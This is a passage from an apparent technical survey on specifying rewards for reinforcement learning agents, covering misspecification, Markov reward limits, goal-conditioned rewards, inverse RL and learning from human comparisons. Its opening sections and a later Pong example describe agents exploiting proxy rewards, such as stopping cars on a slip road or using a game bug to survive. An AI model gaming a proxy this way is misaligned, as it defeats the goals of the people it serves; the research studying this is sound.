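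The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road, where the agent controls some cars and simulated human drivers control the rest. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes, but the proxy is based on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars smoothly, which slightly slowed the motorway traffic. Larger networks learned to stop their own cars on the slip road. The cars on the motorway, which outnumbered the stopped cars, then never had to slow down, so the average speed rose. Average commuting time also rose, because the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived.

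A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes in behaviour phase transitions and point out that extrapolating from weaker agents does not reliably predict them.

Checking the proxy's correlation with the true reward wouldn't have been enough either. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes for each policy they examined, and it was usually strongly positive even where hacking occurred. The exception was the proxy that replaced commuting time with speed.

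They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. The three detectors scored up to 89%, but each fell below 60% on at least one of the five test sets.

In Riverraid, larger networks did better on both the training reward and the true reward. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. Some agents, though, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

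The experiments show that a misspecified reward can become more harmful as an agent improves. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Pan and colleagues chose both the proxies and the true rewards. In the diabetes task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, for a patient who cares more about cost than risk, and a patient with different priorities might consider the same policy a success.

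### A goal that no reward can express

In all these cases a correct reward exists, even if the designer chose another. For some goals, however, no Markov reward is correct. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current state and action, and is the standard kind in reinforcement learning.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions. The example could describe a guard robot that alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and patrols each one by turning left (L) or right (R). Its owner wants it to turn in different directions in the two rooms, so that intruders can't predict its route from one room to the next, but doesn't mind which direction it turns in which room. The acceptable policies are LR (left in room 1 and right in room 2) and RL, and the unacceptable ones are LL and RR.

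Let n₁ and n₂ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two rooms. They are the same for every policy, because the robot's choices don't affect where it goes next. The values of the four policies, meaning their expected returns, are:

V(LR) = n₁r(1, L) + n₂r(2, R)

V(RL) = n₁r(1, R) + n₂r(2, L)

V(LL) = n₁r(1, L) + n₂r(2, L)

V(RR) = n₁r(1, R) + n₂r(2, R)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

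V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR)

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. That is impossible whatever four rewards the designer chooses, so every Markov reward is misspecified for this goal. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the rules for how the agent moves between states doesn't help.

The designer can express this goal by adding memory to the robot's state, so that it includes the direction the robot took in the previous room. The reward can then be 1 whenever the current direction differs from the previous one, and 0 otherwise. After the first room, LR and RL earn 1 at every step, while LL and RR earn nothing. The reward is still Markov because the previous direction is now part of the state.

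The practical damage is limited in this example because the owner would be satisfied with either acceptable policy. Rewarding left in room 1 and right in room 2 would produce LR. It would also make RL the worst policy, which misrepresents what the owner wants but does no harm if the robot learns LR.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and treated each set as a goal. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these goals could not be expressed by any Markov reward. Goals became harder to express as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, it needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and nobody has these for a robot working in a kitchen.

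They show that a goal can have a correct reward in each of several environments but no single reward that is correct in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions. A designer who wants a generalist agent to pursue one goal in different environments may therefore need a richer state or several reward rules.

### Which preferences fit a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

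1. Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

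The first four are standard axioms of rational choice from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and guarantee that a single number can represent the value of each history. Temporal γ-indifference makes it possible to build that number up step by step:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here u is the value of a history, and h is what follows step t. The factor γ(t) can weaken a preference about what follows but can't reverse it. The guard robot's owner, however, has a preference that reverses. The owner prefers a right turn in room 2 after a left turn in room 1, and a left turn in room 2 after a right turn in room 1.

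Safety limits can violate independence. Suppose a robot must deliver as many mugs as possible while keeping the chance of breaking one at or below 1%. A fast method has a 2% chance of a breakage and a slow method has none, so the slow method is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now let the robot toss a coin and stay still if it lands heads. Using the fast method on tails brings the overall chance of a breakage down to the permitted 1%, and delivers more mugs than using the slow method on tails. The fast method is now better, although both methods were mixed with the same chance of staying still, which under independence should not change the preference. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and cite Szepesvári's result that, in general, no single reward can replace such a limit.

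A risk-averse agent may need memory. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it cares enough about keeping the total predictable, it should choose the opposite of what it received, but it can do this only if its state records the first amount. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for expressing goals of this kind. It also covers goals with several objectives and modal goals. Modal goals concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

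### Keeping several rewards separate

Some researchers would give the agent several rewards at once instead of combining them into one. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make this case in reply to Silver and colleagues' hypothesis that a single reward is enough. They argue that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum can't represent every reasonable way to balance them.

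Suppose a household robot can follow one of three policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and a balanced one scores 4 for each. If the designer adds up the scores with weights that sum to 1, the balanced policy always gets 4. At least one weight must be 0.5 or more, so one of the other two policies always gets at least 5. The balanced policy can never get the highest total, although many owners would choose it.

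Strict priorities cause a similar problem. An owner might want the robot to avoid breakages first and consider speed only when two plans are equally safe. A designer could give a very large penalty for a breakage, but a gain in speed would still outweigh a small enough increase in the risk of one.

An agent that learns from separate rewards can also prepare for changes in what its owner wants, which an agent that sees only the combined reward can't readily do. Vamplew and colleagues describe agents that learn policies for several possible trade-offs at once and can switch between those policies almost immediately.

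Separate rewards don't reduce the work of specification, however, because each one can still be misspecified and someone has to choose the rule for trading them off. Bowling and colleagues also note that preferences that need several rewards must violate at least one of the five conditions. That drawback may be worth accepting in order to express a safety limit.

### How flaws add up over a thousand rewards

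Even if every goal has a correct reward, a designer who writes many rewards will almost certainly get some wrong. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 reward functions, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw. On average, 20 will be flawed, and the chance that none is flawed is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. To have an even chance of no flaws, the designer would have to reduce the flaw rate to about 0.07%.

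The 2% is illustrative but not pessimistic. More than one of Meta-World's first 50 rewards had a serious flaw, which is a rate of at least 4%.

The calculation also assumes that the flaws are independent, but rewards that share code can share a bug. If one model supplies all 1,000 rewards, a single blind spot in that model may affect hundreds of them or none.

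## One reward rule for many goals

Instead of writing 1,000 reward functions, a designer can write one that takes the goal as an input. The distance formula for the mug does this for positions. Some researchers train a policy on a single rule of this kind that covers a family of goals. Others train the agent before it has any reward, so that it can respond immediately to whatever reward someone supplies later.

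### The goal as an input

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) write the rule in a general form:

r(s, g) = 1 if d(f(s), g) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the state the agent has just reached and g is the goal. f picks out the part of the state that matters, d measures the distance between that part and the goal, and ε is the tolerance. For the mug, f(s) is the mug's position, d is the straight-line distance, and ε might be 5 cm. If the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal and rewards are not discounted, the expected return is the probability of success.

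This one line covers infinitely many goals, but the designer's choices of f, d and ε apply to all of them. If f returns only the mug's position, the robot can earn the full reward at any target in the house even if the mug is upside down, but correcting f once fixes the fault for every target.

The tolerance can also be wrong. If the mug's target spot is 4 cm from the edge of the shelf, a tolerance of 5 cm rewards a robot for holding the mug in mid-air just past the edge. A tolerance of 1 mm would rule this out, but the robot might never earn a reward.

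The agent also has to learn to reach goals it hasn't practised. Many algorithms choose actions using a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each state. An earlier system, Horde, learned a separate value function for every goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) instead trains a single network to estimate V(s, g), the value of state s when the goal is g. Nearby goals usually have similar values, so what the network learns about one goal can help with others.

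Schaul and colleagues trained such a network on a random half of the goals in a small grid world, and its values were useful for the other half. Goals in new regions were harder. When trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, the network produced a policy for goals in the fourth room that scored 24%, on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is optimal. The researchers chose to "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from", and mostly treated reaching a given state as the goal.

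### Learning from failures

A rule that covers many goals can still be sparse, so an untrained robot may go thousands of episodes without a reward. Hindsight experience replay, the re-scoring method that helped Plappert and colleagues' simulated robots learn from sparse rewards, gets round this in four steps:

1. The robot attempts a goal g, and the algorithm stores every state, action and reward.
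2. The algorithm picks another goal g′ that the robot did reach, such as the object's final position.
3. It stores a second copy of the episode with g′ in place of g, and recalculates the rewards.
4. It trains the policy on both copies.

Suppose a robot has to push a box 30 cm along a table, to within 5 cm. It receives a reward of −1 after each action that leaves the box outside that range and 0 otherwise. After four actions, the box has moved only 20 cm.

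| Action | Box position afterwards | Reward for the 30 cm goal | Reward for a 20 cm goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 14 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 20 cm | −1 | 0 |

The original rewards are all the same, so they don't favour any action over another. The recalculated rewards show that the last push moved the box to 20 cm. This evidence is sound because the goal influenced which actions the robot chose but not how the box responded. But the learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions that the robot chose while pursuing a different goal.

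*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on a simulated arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. A standard algorithm couldn't solve any of these tasks from sparse rewards, but solved all three almost perfectly with hindsight replay. The best version gave each step four or eight extra goals, taken from positions that the object reached later in the same episode. For evaluation, success meant getting the object within 7 cm of its target for pushing and lifting, and within 20 cm for sliding.

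The robot needed extra help to learn lifting, so Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of its training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out this head start, and hindsight replay failed every time, probably because a robot that never lifts the box only moves it to places on the table, so its relabelled episodes contain no examples of lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the head start was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

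They also ran the lifting policy on a physical robot, using a separate network to locate the box in camera images. The policy succeeded in two of five attempts. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

Hindsight replay requires naming a goal that each state satisfies. This is trivial when the task is to move a box, because the box's position is itself a possible goal. It is much harder when a Minecraft agent fails to build a haunted house, because a program would need to describe whatever the agent built instead. Later work on robots does the reverse, relabelling successes at one task as failures at others to train reward models.

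### When distance misleads

A designer could make the rule dense by rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several such rewards, but the arm failed at all three tasks with each of them, even with hindsight replay. It sometimes learned not to touch the box, probably because pushing the box the wrong way lowered its reward.

Florensa and colleagues found something similar with a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to stay still when its reward was the negative distance to the target. The same kind of reward worked perfectly for a simple point that could move straight to its target. Straight-line distance is therefore a reasonable guide in open space but a poor one when the agent has to go around something or get into position first. A target behind a wall might be 20 cm away in a straight line but 10 metres away through the door, so the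 robot must first move away from the target to reach it.

### Goals that the agent sets for itself

Florensa and colleagues also automated the choice of practice goals, because random goals are often impossible or too hard for the agent to learn anything from them. In their method, Goal GAN, one network proposes goals and another learns to recognise those that the agent currently reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. The first network learns to propose goals that the second accepts. As the agent improves, its practice goals become harder.

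In a maze with several paths, the average success rate over all reachable goals rose from 1.4% in the first round of training to 98% in the hundredth. The four-legged robot also learned faster with Goal GAN than with the other practical methods tested, although only about 20% of its practice goals were at the intended difficulty.

The agent generates only g, and people still choose f, d and ε, although Florensa and colleagues describe the method as an agent generating its own reward functions. Of the 41 numbers in the four-legged robot's state, f keeps only the two horizontal coordinates of its centre of mass. The rule therefore gives the same reward whether the robot arrives on its feet or on its back, however many goals Goal GAN proposes.

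### Pictures as goals

A goal can also be a picture of the desired state. In some grid-world experiments, Schaul and colleagues gave the network both the current state and the goal as grids of pixels. Checking whether the two images match exactly makes sense in a grid world, where a state always looks the same, but not in a kitchen, where its appearance can vary.

Suppose the goal is a 100 × 100 greyscale photograph of a mug on a shelf, and the mug covers 200 pixels. If the mug is in the wrong place, about 400 pixels differ from the photograph, 200 where the mug should be and 200 where it is. If each differs by 100 brightness levels, the total difference is 40,000. Now suppose the mug is in the right place but a slightly dimmer lamp lowers all 10,000 pixels by 5 levels. The total difference is 50,000, so this rule gives the misplaced mug a higher reward.

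A designer can instead compare the images using a neural network that is less sensitive to lighting. The network then determines which differences count, and it may also ignore a crack in the mug. A photograph of the goal also specifies too much, because it shows the kettle in one place without indicating that the kettle may move. A sentence describing the goal can leave the kettle out, but then a model has to determine whether the sentence is true of the scene.

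### Learning before the reward arrives

All the methods so far require the designer to know the family of goals before training. An agent can handle a reward specified after training because expected return is a weighted sum. It can learn in advance which outcomes each policy tends to produce, then weight those outcomes by their rewards when the reward is given.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards built from a list of components:

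r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each component c measures something about a step, and each weight w sets how much its component counts. For every policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each component. These totals are called the policy's successor features. When the weights change, the agent can calculate the policy's new value without more training.

Suppose c₁ counts mugs delivered and c₂ counts mugs broken. A fast policy has expected totals of 10 deliveries and 1 breakage, and a careful policy has 6 and 0.1. If the reward is 1 per delivery and −2 per breakage, the fast policy has a value of 8 and the careful one 5.8. If the reward per breakage is −10 instead, the values are 0 and 5, so the agent should switch to the careful policy. The agent can also combine policies by computing the value of each action under each stored policy in every state and taking the action with the highest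 value. Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the values are accurate, this does at least as well as any of the stored policies.

This approach is limited by its list of components. If none of them records spilt coffee, directly or indirectly, no choice of weights can penalize the agent for spilling it. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantees still hold for rewards outside the list, but those guarantees don't identify the missing component.

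In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) also use stored reward components, but train one policy that takes the reward's settings as an input. The agent collects experience under its main reward. The algorithm then rescores that experience under other rewards, for example by multiplying each component's weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. This improved performance on the main reward by about 10% across 23 simulated tasks.

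It also let them change the agent's behaviour after training. They tested this with rewards for different running speeds and standing heights, and with penalties on movement. The agent averaged 0.58 on these alternative rewards, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained only on the main reward. Scores were lower for alternatives that differed more from the main reward, because the agent had less relevant experience to learn from.

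This could let a designer fix some misspecified rewards without retraining the agent. If the reward is misweighted, in Pan and colleagues' terms, the designer could adjust the weights. But if the reward measures average speed when the designer cares about commuting time, this works only if commuting time is one of the stored components.

### One representation for every reward

Forward-backward representations remove the need to list components. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two networks, F and B, on experience with no rewards. Each output is a list of d numbers, and another list of d numbers, z, selects a policy. Training aims to make the product

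F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

predict how often the agent will visit state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. Later visits count for less, and the prediction is relative to how common s′ is in the training data. Policy z always takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z.

When someone supplies a reward r, the agent calculates

z = average of r(s)B(s) over the stored states

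and follows that policy. To see why this works, note that the value of an action is the sum of the rewards in future states, weighted by how often the agent will visit them. Replacing the visits with F · B and averaging over the stored states gives F(s, a, z) · z. The policy therefore takes the action with the highest value according to its own value function. A policy that does this in every state is optimal, so with perfect training the method would give an optimal policy for any reward.

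For example, suppose the agent has stored 10,000 states, and the mug is on the shelf in 50 of them. Someone gives those 50 states a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The agent adds up B for the 50 states and divides by 10,000 to get z, which determines its policy. For a single target state g, it can use z = B(g). To penalize a forbidden state h, it can use z = B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets the size of the penalty. An agent trained only to reach target states can't add such a penalty after training, because it can only take a target state as its goal.

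Touati and Ollivier tested this in mazes, on a simulated arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With enough dimensions, the agent reached targets on the arm and in Ms. Pac-Man about as well as agents trained specifically to reach them. It also avoided forbidden places that the researchers added after training.

However, a reward function can contain far more information than the d numbers in z. Touati and Ollivier write, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." With d = 25 in a small maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal because the representation blurred the reward across neighbouring squares. This resembles the robot that hovers beside the shelf, but here the reward is correct and the representation loses part of it. For Ms. Pac-Man, they trained B only on the player's position, so the agent could not have pursued a reward that depended on the monsters' positions.

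*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proved that this limit is fundamental. An exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action, which means infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. This rules out a guarantee for every reward, though the rewards people care about may not be among those affected.

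They also found that training didn't settle on the right answer even in an environment with three states and three actions. F and the policies depend on each other, so updating one changes the target for the other. Their simpler version learns F for the fixed policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It raised the average score for a simulated four-legged robot from 246 to 645, though it did worse than the original on two of the ten groups of tasks. It may also miss the best policy when finding it takes several rounds of improvement.

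### Humanoids that take rewards as prompts

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to a simulated humanoid with 23 moving body parts. Its model, Meta Motivo, can take a reward function, a target pose or a movement to copy, with no further training for each one. It was competitive with methods trained for specific tasks.

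Forward-backward training alone gives an agent little basis for choosing which of the many possible movements to learn well, and it can collapse to a few poor policies. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added recordings of human movement. During training, a second network learned to distinguish the recorded poses from the humanoid's own, and the humanoid received a bonus for poses the network couldn't distinguish from recorded ones. The recordings had no task labels and nobody wrote a reward for each task, but the choice of recordings still favoured some behaviours over others and so influenced which rewards the humanoid could pursue well.

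Meta Motivo observes only its own body, so it can optimize a reward for raising an arm but not one for moving a mug. *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on Meta Motivo's algorithm and also controls humanoids. *OMG* (2026) notes that models like these work close to the level of individual movements, and focuses on translating language, audio and human motion into movements a robot can perform.

These agents, usually called behavioural foundation models, are also less general than "every reward" suggests. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent trained for a fixed environment. A household robot would need a representation that also worked in kitchens it had never seen.

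### Spilling, politeness and tidiness

All these methods work well when the goal is a position or pose, but many household goals are harder to express. One example is "carry the coffee to the table without spilling it". If f returns only the mug's position, a robot that spills half the coffee on the way earns the full reward. Hindsight replay would even relabel an episode as a success if the mug arrived empty. The designer could have f also return the amount of coffee in the mug, but the robot could then spill some and top it up from the pot. Ruling that out requires a record of past spills in the state.

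With a forward-backward representation, someone could subtract a penalty from the reward for states in which coffee is spilling. They would have to choose the penalty's weight, λ, which determines how much spilling is acceptable for a delivery. B would also have to distinguish those states from ones in which the coffee stays in the mug, and the two may differ by perhaps a few pixels.

"Hand over the mug politely" is harder still, because there is no obvious choice of f. A designer might require the robot to approach slowly and stop half a metre away, but it could do both while interrupting a conversation. People could instead score stored states for politeness, and the agent could learn a policy from those scores. But a single state may look the same whether the robot waited for a pause or talked over someone, so the scores would also need to reflect what happened before it.

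The goal "keep the room tidy" has no final state, and a huge number of arrangements would satisfy it. A photograph of the tidy room would be a poor goal, because the robot would treat a guest's coat as a mistake. The owner could instead label a few thousand pictures as tidy or untidy and reward the robot for every minute that the room is tidy. The robot might then learn to lock everyone out, because the labels cover only tidiness and the owner also wants people to be able to use the room.

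If the representation captured the relevant differences, the robot could turn a corrected set of labels into a new policy by taking an average, with no new training run. Learning policies for many goals would then take far less compute. But the labels are still a reward function, and a person, or a model standing in for one, has to decide what counts as tidy.

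## Rewards learned from human demonstrations and comparisons

Someone who can't write a rule for tidiness can still show a robot how to tidy a room, or pick the better of two attempts by the robot. Researchers can infer a reward function from such demonstrations or comparisons instead of writing it by hand. This requires people to supply enough of them to determine the reward.

### Working backwards from behaviour

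Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make a set of demonstrations optimal. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's actions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goal behind them, which a robot could then pursue with different actions in a different room.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, give the example of a person who guides a robot arm along a curved path, close to a human and away from a laptop. The person may want the arm to stay near the human, avoid the laptop or do both, or may just like curved paths. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Adding a potential-based shaping reward to any of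 these gives another reward that fits, because such shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. But "avoid the laptop" and "stay near the human" may favour the same path on one table and different paths once the human moves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that if demonstrators choose partly at random, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. The robot's owner would then have to give demonstrations in several settings.

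Randomness in the demonstrator's choices also helps to rule out the zero reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people take a path with probability

P(path) = e^R(path) / Z

Here R(path) is the path's total reward, and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path's probability grows exponentially with its reward, but worse paths remain possible, so the method still works if an occasional demonstration is poor. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the demonstrations' average features, so it adds no further preferences between paths. Training adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

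Suppose the demonstrator can go round the laptop or over it, and goes round nine times and over once. Under a zero reward, each path has a probability of 0.5, so these ten choices have a probability of 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. If going round earns 2.2 more than going over, the probability of going round is 0.9, and the ten choices have a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039. The second reward makes the observed choices about 40 times more likely.

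Ziebart and colleagues used the method to learn the preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of driving. They used one set of weights on 22 road features, such as speed limits and left turns, for every destination. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance driven on 53% of test trips, compared with 43% when always predicting the fastest route and 51% for the best alternative method.

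Maximum entropy leaves part of the ambiguity in place, however. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the full set of rewards that lead to a known policy π in a given environment. Leaving out the time indices, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

where ν can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of the episode. The last two terms are a potential-based hint with φ = −ν, averaged over the possible next states. If ν is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is just the log of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. That reward fits perfectly but contains nothing beyond the demonstrator's habits, so it may be useless when the environment changes.

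Degenerate solutions are still a practical problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that an algorithm may return a constant reward unless researchers add constraints or choose a suitable objective, such as one that separates the demonstrators from a worse baseline policy.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer may have a written reward that works in testing but may fail elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, keep this reward but have the robot treat it as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

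P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in training)

β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives the probability of each possible true reward given the written one.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer never thought about lava, and the training map has none. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on that map as the reward the designer wrote. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about how the designer would value lava, whatever number it assigns.

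The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose crossing one cell of lava avoids a detour that would lose 4 points, and the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points. Crossing would then score −6, 4 or 14 points relative to the detour. The average is 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case, −6, so it would take the detour.

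On simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. The task became much harder when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. A household robot that often encounters unfamiliar objects might do very little. The method can limit the damage from a misspecified reward, but the designer still has to write a reward for each task.

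### Choosing between two clips

Both demonstrations and written rewards require someone who knows how to do the task or describe it. Comparisons only require someone who can recognise the better of two attempts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on such comparisons, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives clips A and B total rewards of R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

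P(A preferred) = e^R_A / (e^R_A + e^R_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Suppose clip A shows a robot lifting a mug cleanly, and the reward model scores its three steps 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, a total of 2.0. In clip B the gripper knocks the mug, and the scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, a total of 0.8. The difference is 1.2, so the model's predicted probability that a person will prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2) ≈ 0.77. Training minimises the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.26 if the person picks A and 1.46 if the person picks B, so the less likely choice changes the model more.

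The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 5 to the reward at every step of both clips leaves the prediction at 0.77, so comparisons of equally long clips can't show where zero lies on the reward scale. This would matter if episodes could end early, as in the mug example, but Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, mainly because an early ending can reveal information about the task.

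Their system ran three processes at once. The agent practised using the current reward model, people compared clips of its behaviour lasting one or two seconds, and the system updated the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game on seven Atari games, agents improved substantially on most but often did worse than agents trained on the game's score.

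In 2017, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for this. Such behaviours were far more complex than any that agents had previously learned from human feedback, and the approach later proved effective for language models.

Hwang and colleagues note that each comparison provides at most one bit of information about what the person wants, so learning a single reward can take thousands of comparisons. A vision-language model can make the comparisons instead of a person. *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons to train a general reward model for robots.

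### Separating what to achieve from how

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a research programme based on learned rewards. A reward model would learn what to achieve from a user's feedback, and an agent would learn how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The user could judge outcomes without knowing which actions caused them, and researchers could switch to a more capable agent without starting again. They could also examine the objective separately from the agent's behaviour.

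The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Where judging is also hard, Leike and colleagues suggest training simpler agents to help. For example, a user who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel can't read every draft, but other agents could summarise the plot and check the character development. The user would train these helpers with reward models too. Whether their errors would grow from one round to the next was an open question.

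Leike and colleagues also argue that whenever acceptable behaviour is possible, a correct reward exists, namely one that rewards the agent only if its whole history is acceptable. This reward depends on the history, so it avoids the problem of the guard robot, whose goal no Markov reward could express. But a network still has to learn it from limited feedback.

Learning what to achieve is also hard to separate completely from learning how to achieve it. The reward model has to be accurate for behaviour the agent hasn't tried yet, and the agent's training determines which behaviour people judge. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better, but people then have to keep watching as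 the agent improves.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that success wasn't guaranteed. They called the question of whether better reward models can prevent reward hacking in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

### From one reward model per task to one for many

These methods remove the need to write a reward function, but in their classical forms they need new human data for each task. The comparisons used to teach the backflip contain no information about walking on one leg, so Christiano and colleagues collected another 800 for that task. At an hour per task, MineDojo's 1,560 creative Minecraft tasks would take one person about nine months of full-time work. A company could afford that, but two-second clips would hardly be long enough to judge an agent's attempt to build a haunted house, and every new goal would need more comparisons.

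Each goal needs less human data if one model can learn from all the tasks together. A single-task reward model computes r(o) from an observation o, while a language-conditioned model computes r(o, ℓ), where ℓ is the instruction. The same view can therefore receive different rewards under "go to the cup" and "go to the bed". This is a learned form of the goal-dependent reward R(s, a, g).

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained such a model with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They used 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with 10 demonstrations per task. Each training step had three parts:

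1. Pick a task, its demonstrations and its command, such as "move the cup to the bed".
2. Compute the best policy under the current reward.
3. Raise the reward for what the demonstrator did more often than that policy, and lower it for what the demonstrator did less often.

All the tasks shared one network, so each training step could also change the rewards for other commands. Fu and colleagues tested the model on new combinations of familiar objects and places, and on houses it hadn't seen. The learned rewards transferred to both, whereas policies trained directly to follow the commands did poorly. They argue this is because the reward for "go to the fruit bowl" can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, while the right sequence of actions differs from house to house.

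An agent still needs further reinforcement learning in each new house to turn the transferred reward into behaviour. The set-up also simplified the problem, since a program computed the demonstrations, the commands followed a fixed grammar, and the images came with every object labelled. The tasks involved only 14 kinds of object, and the tests included no unfamiliar ones.

Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, learned a policy and a reward together. They used a network to generate new language goals for existing episodes, much as hindsight replay does with positions. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains one reward model on human comparisons of robot behaviour. People name the aspects they compare in their own words, and the model takes the aspect as an input. The policy trains on these rewards without merging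 them into one, which lets it combine behaviours that no demonstration contained.

### Using language to narrow down the reward

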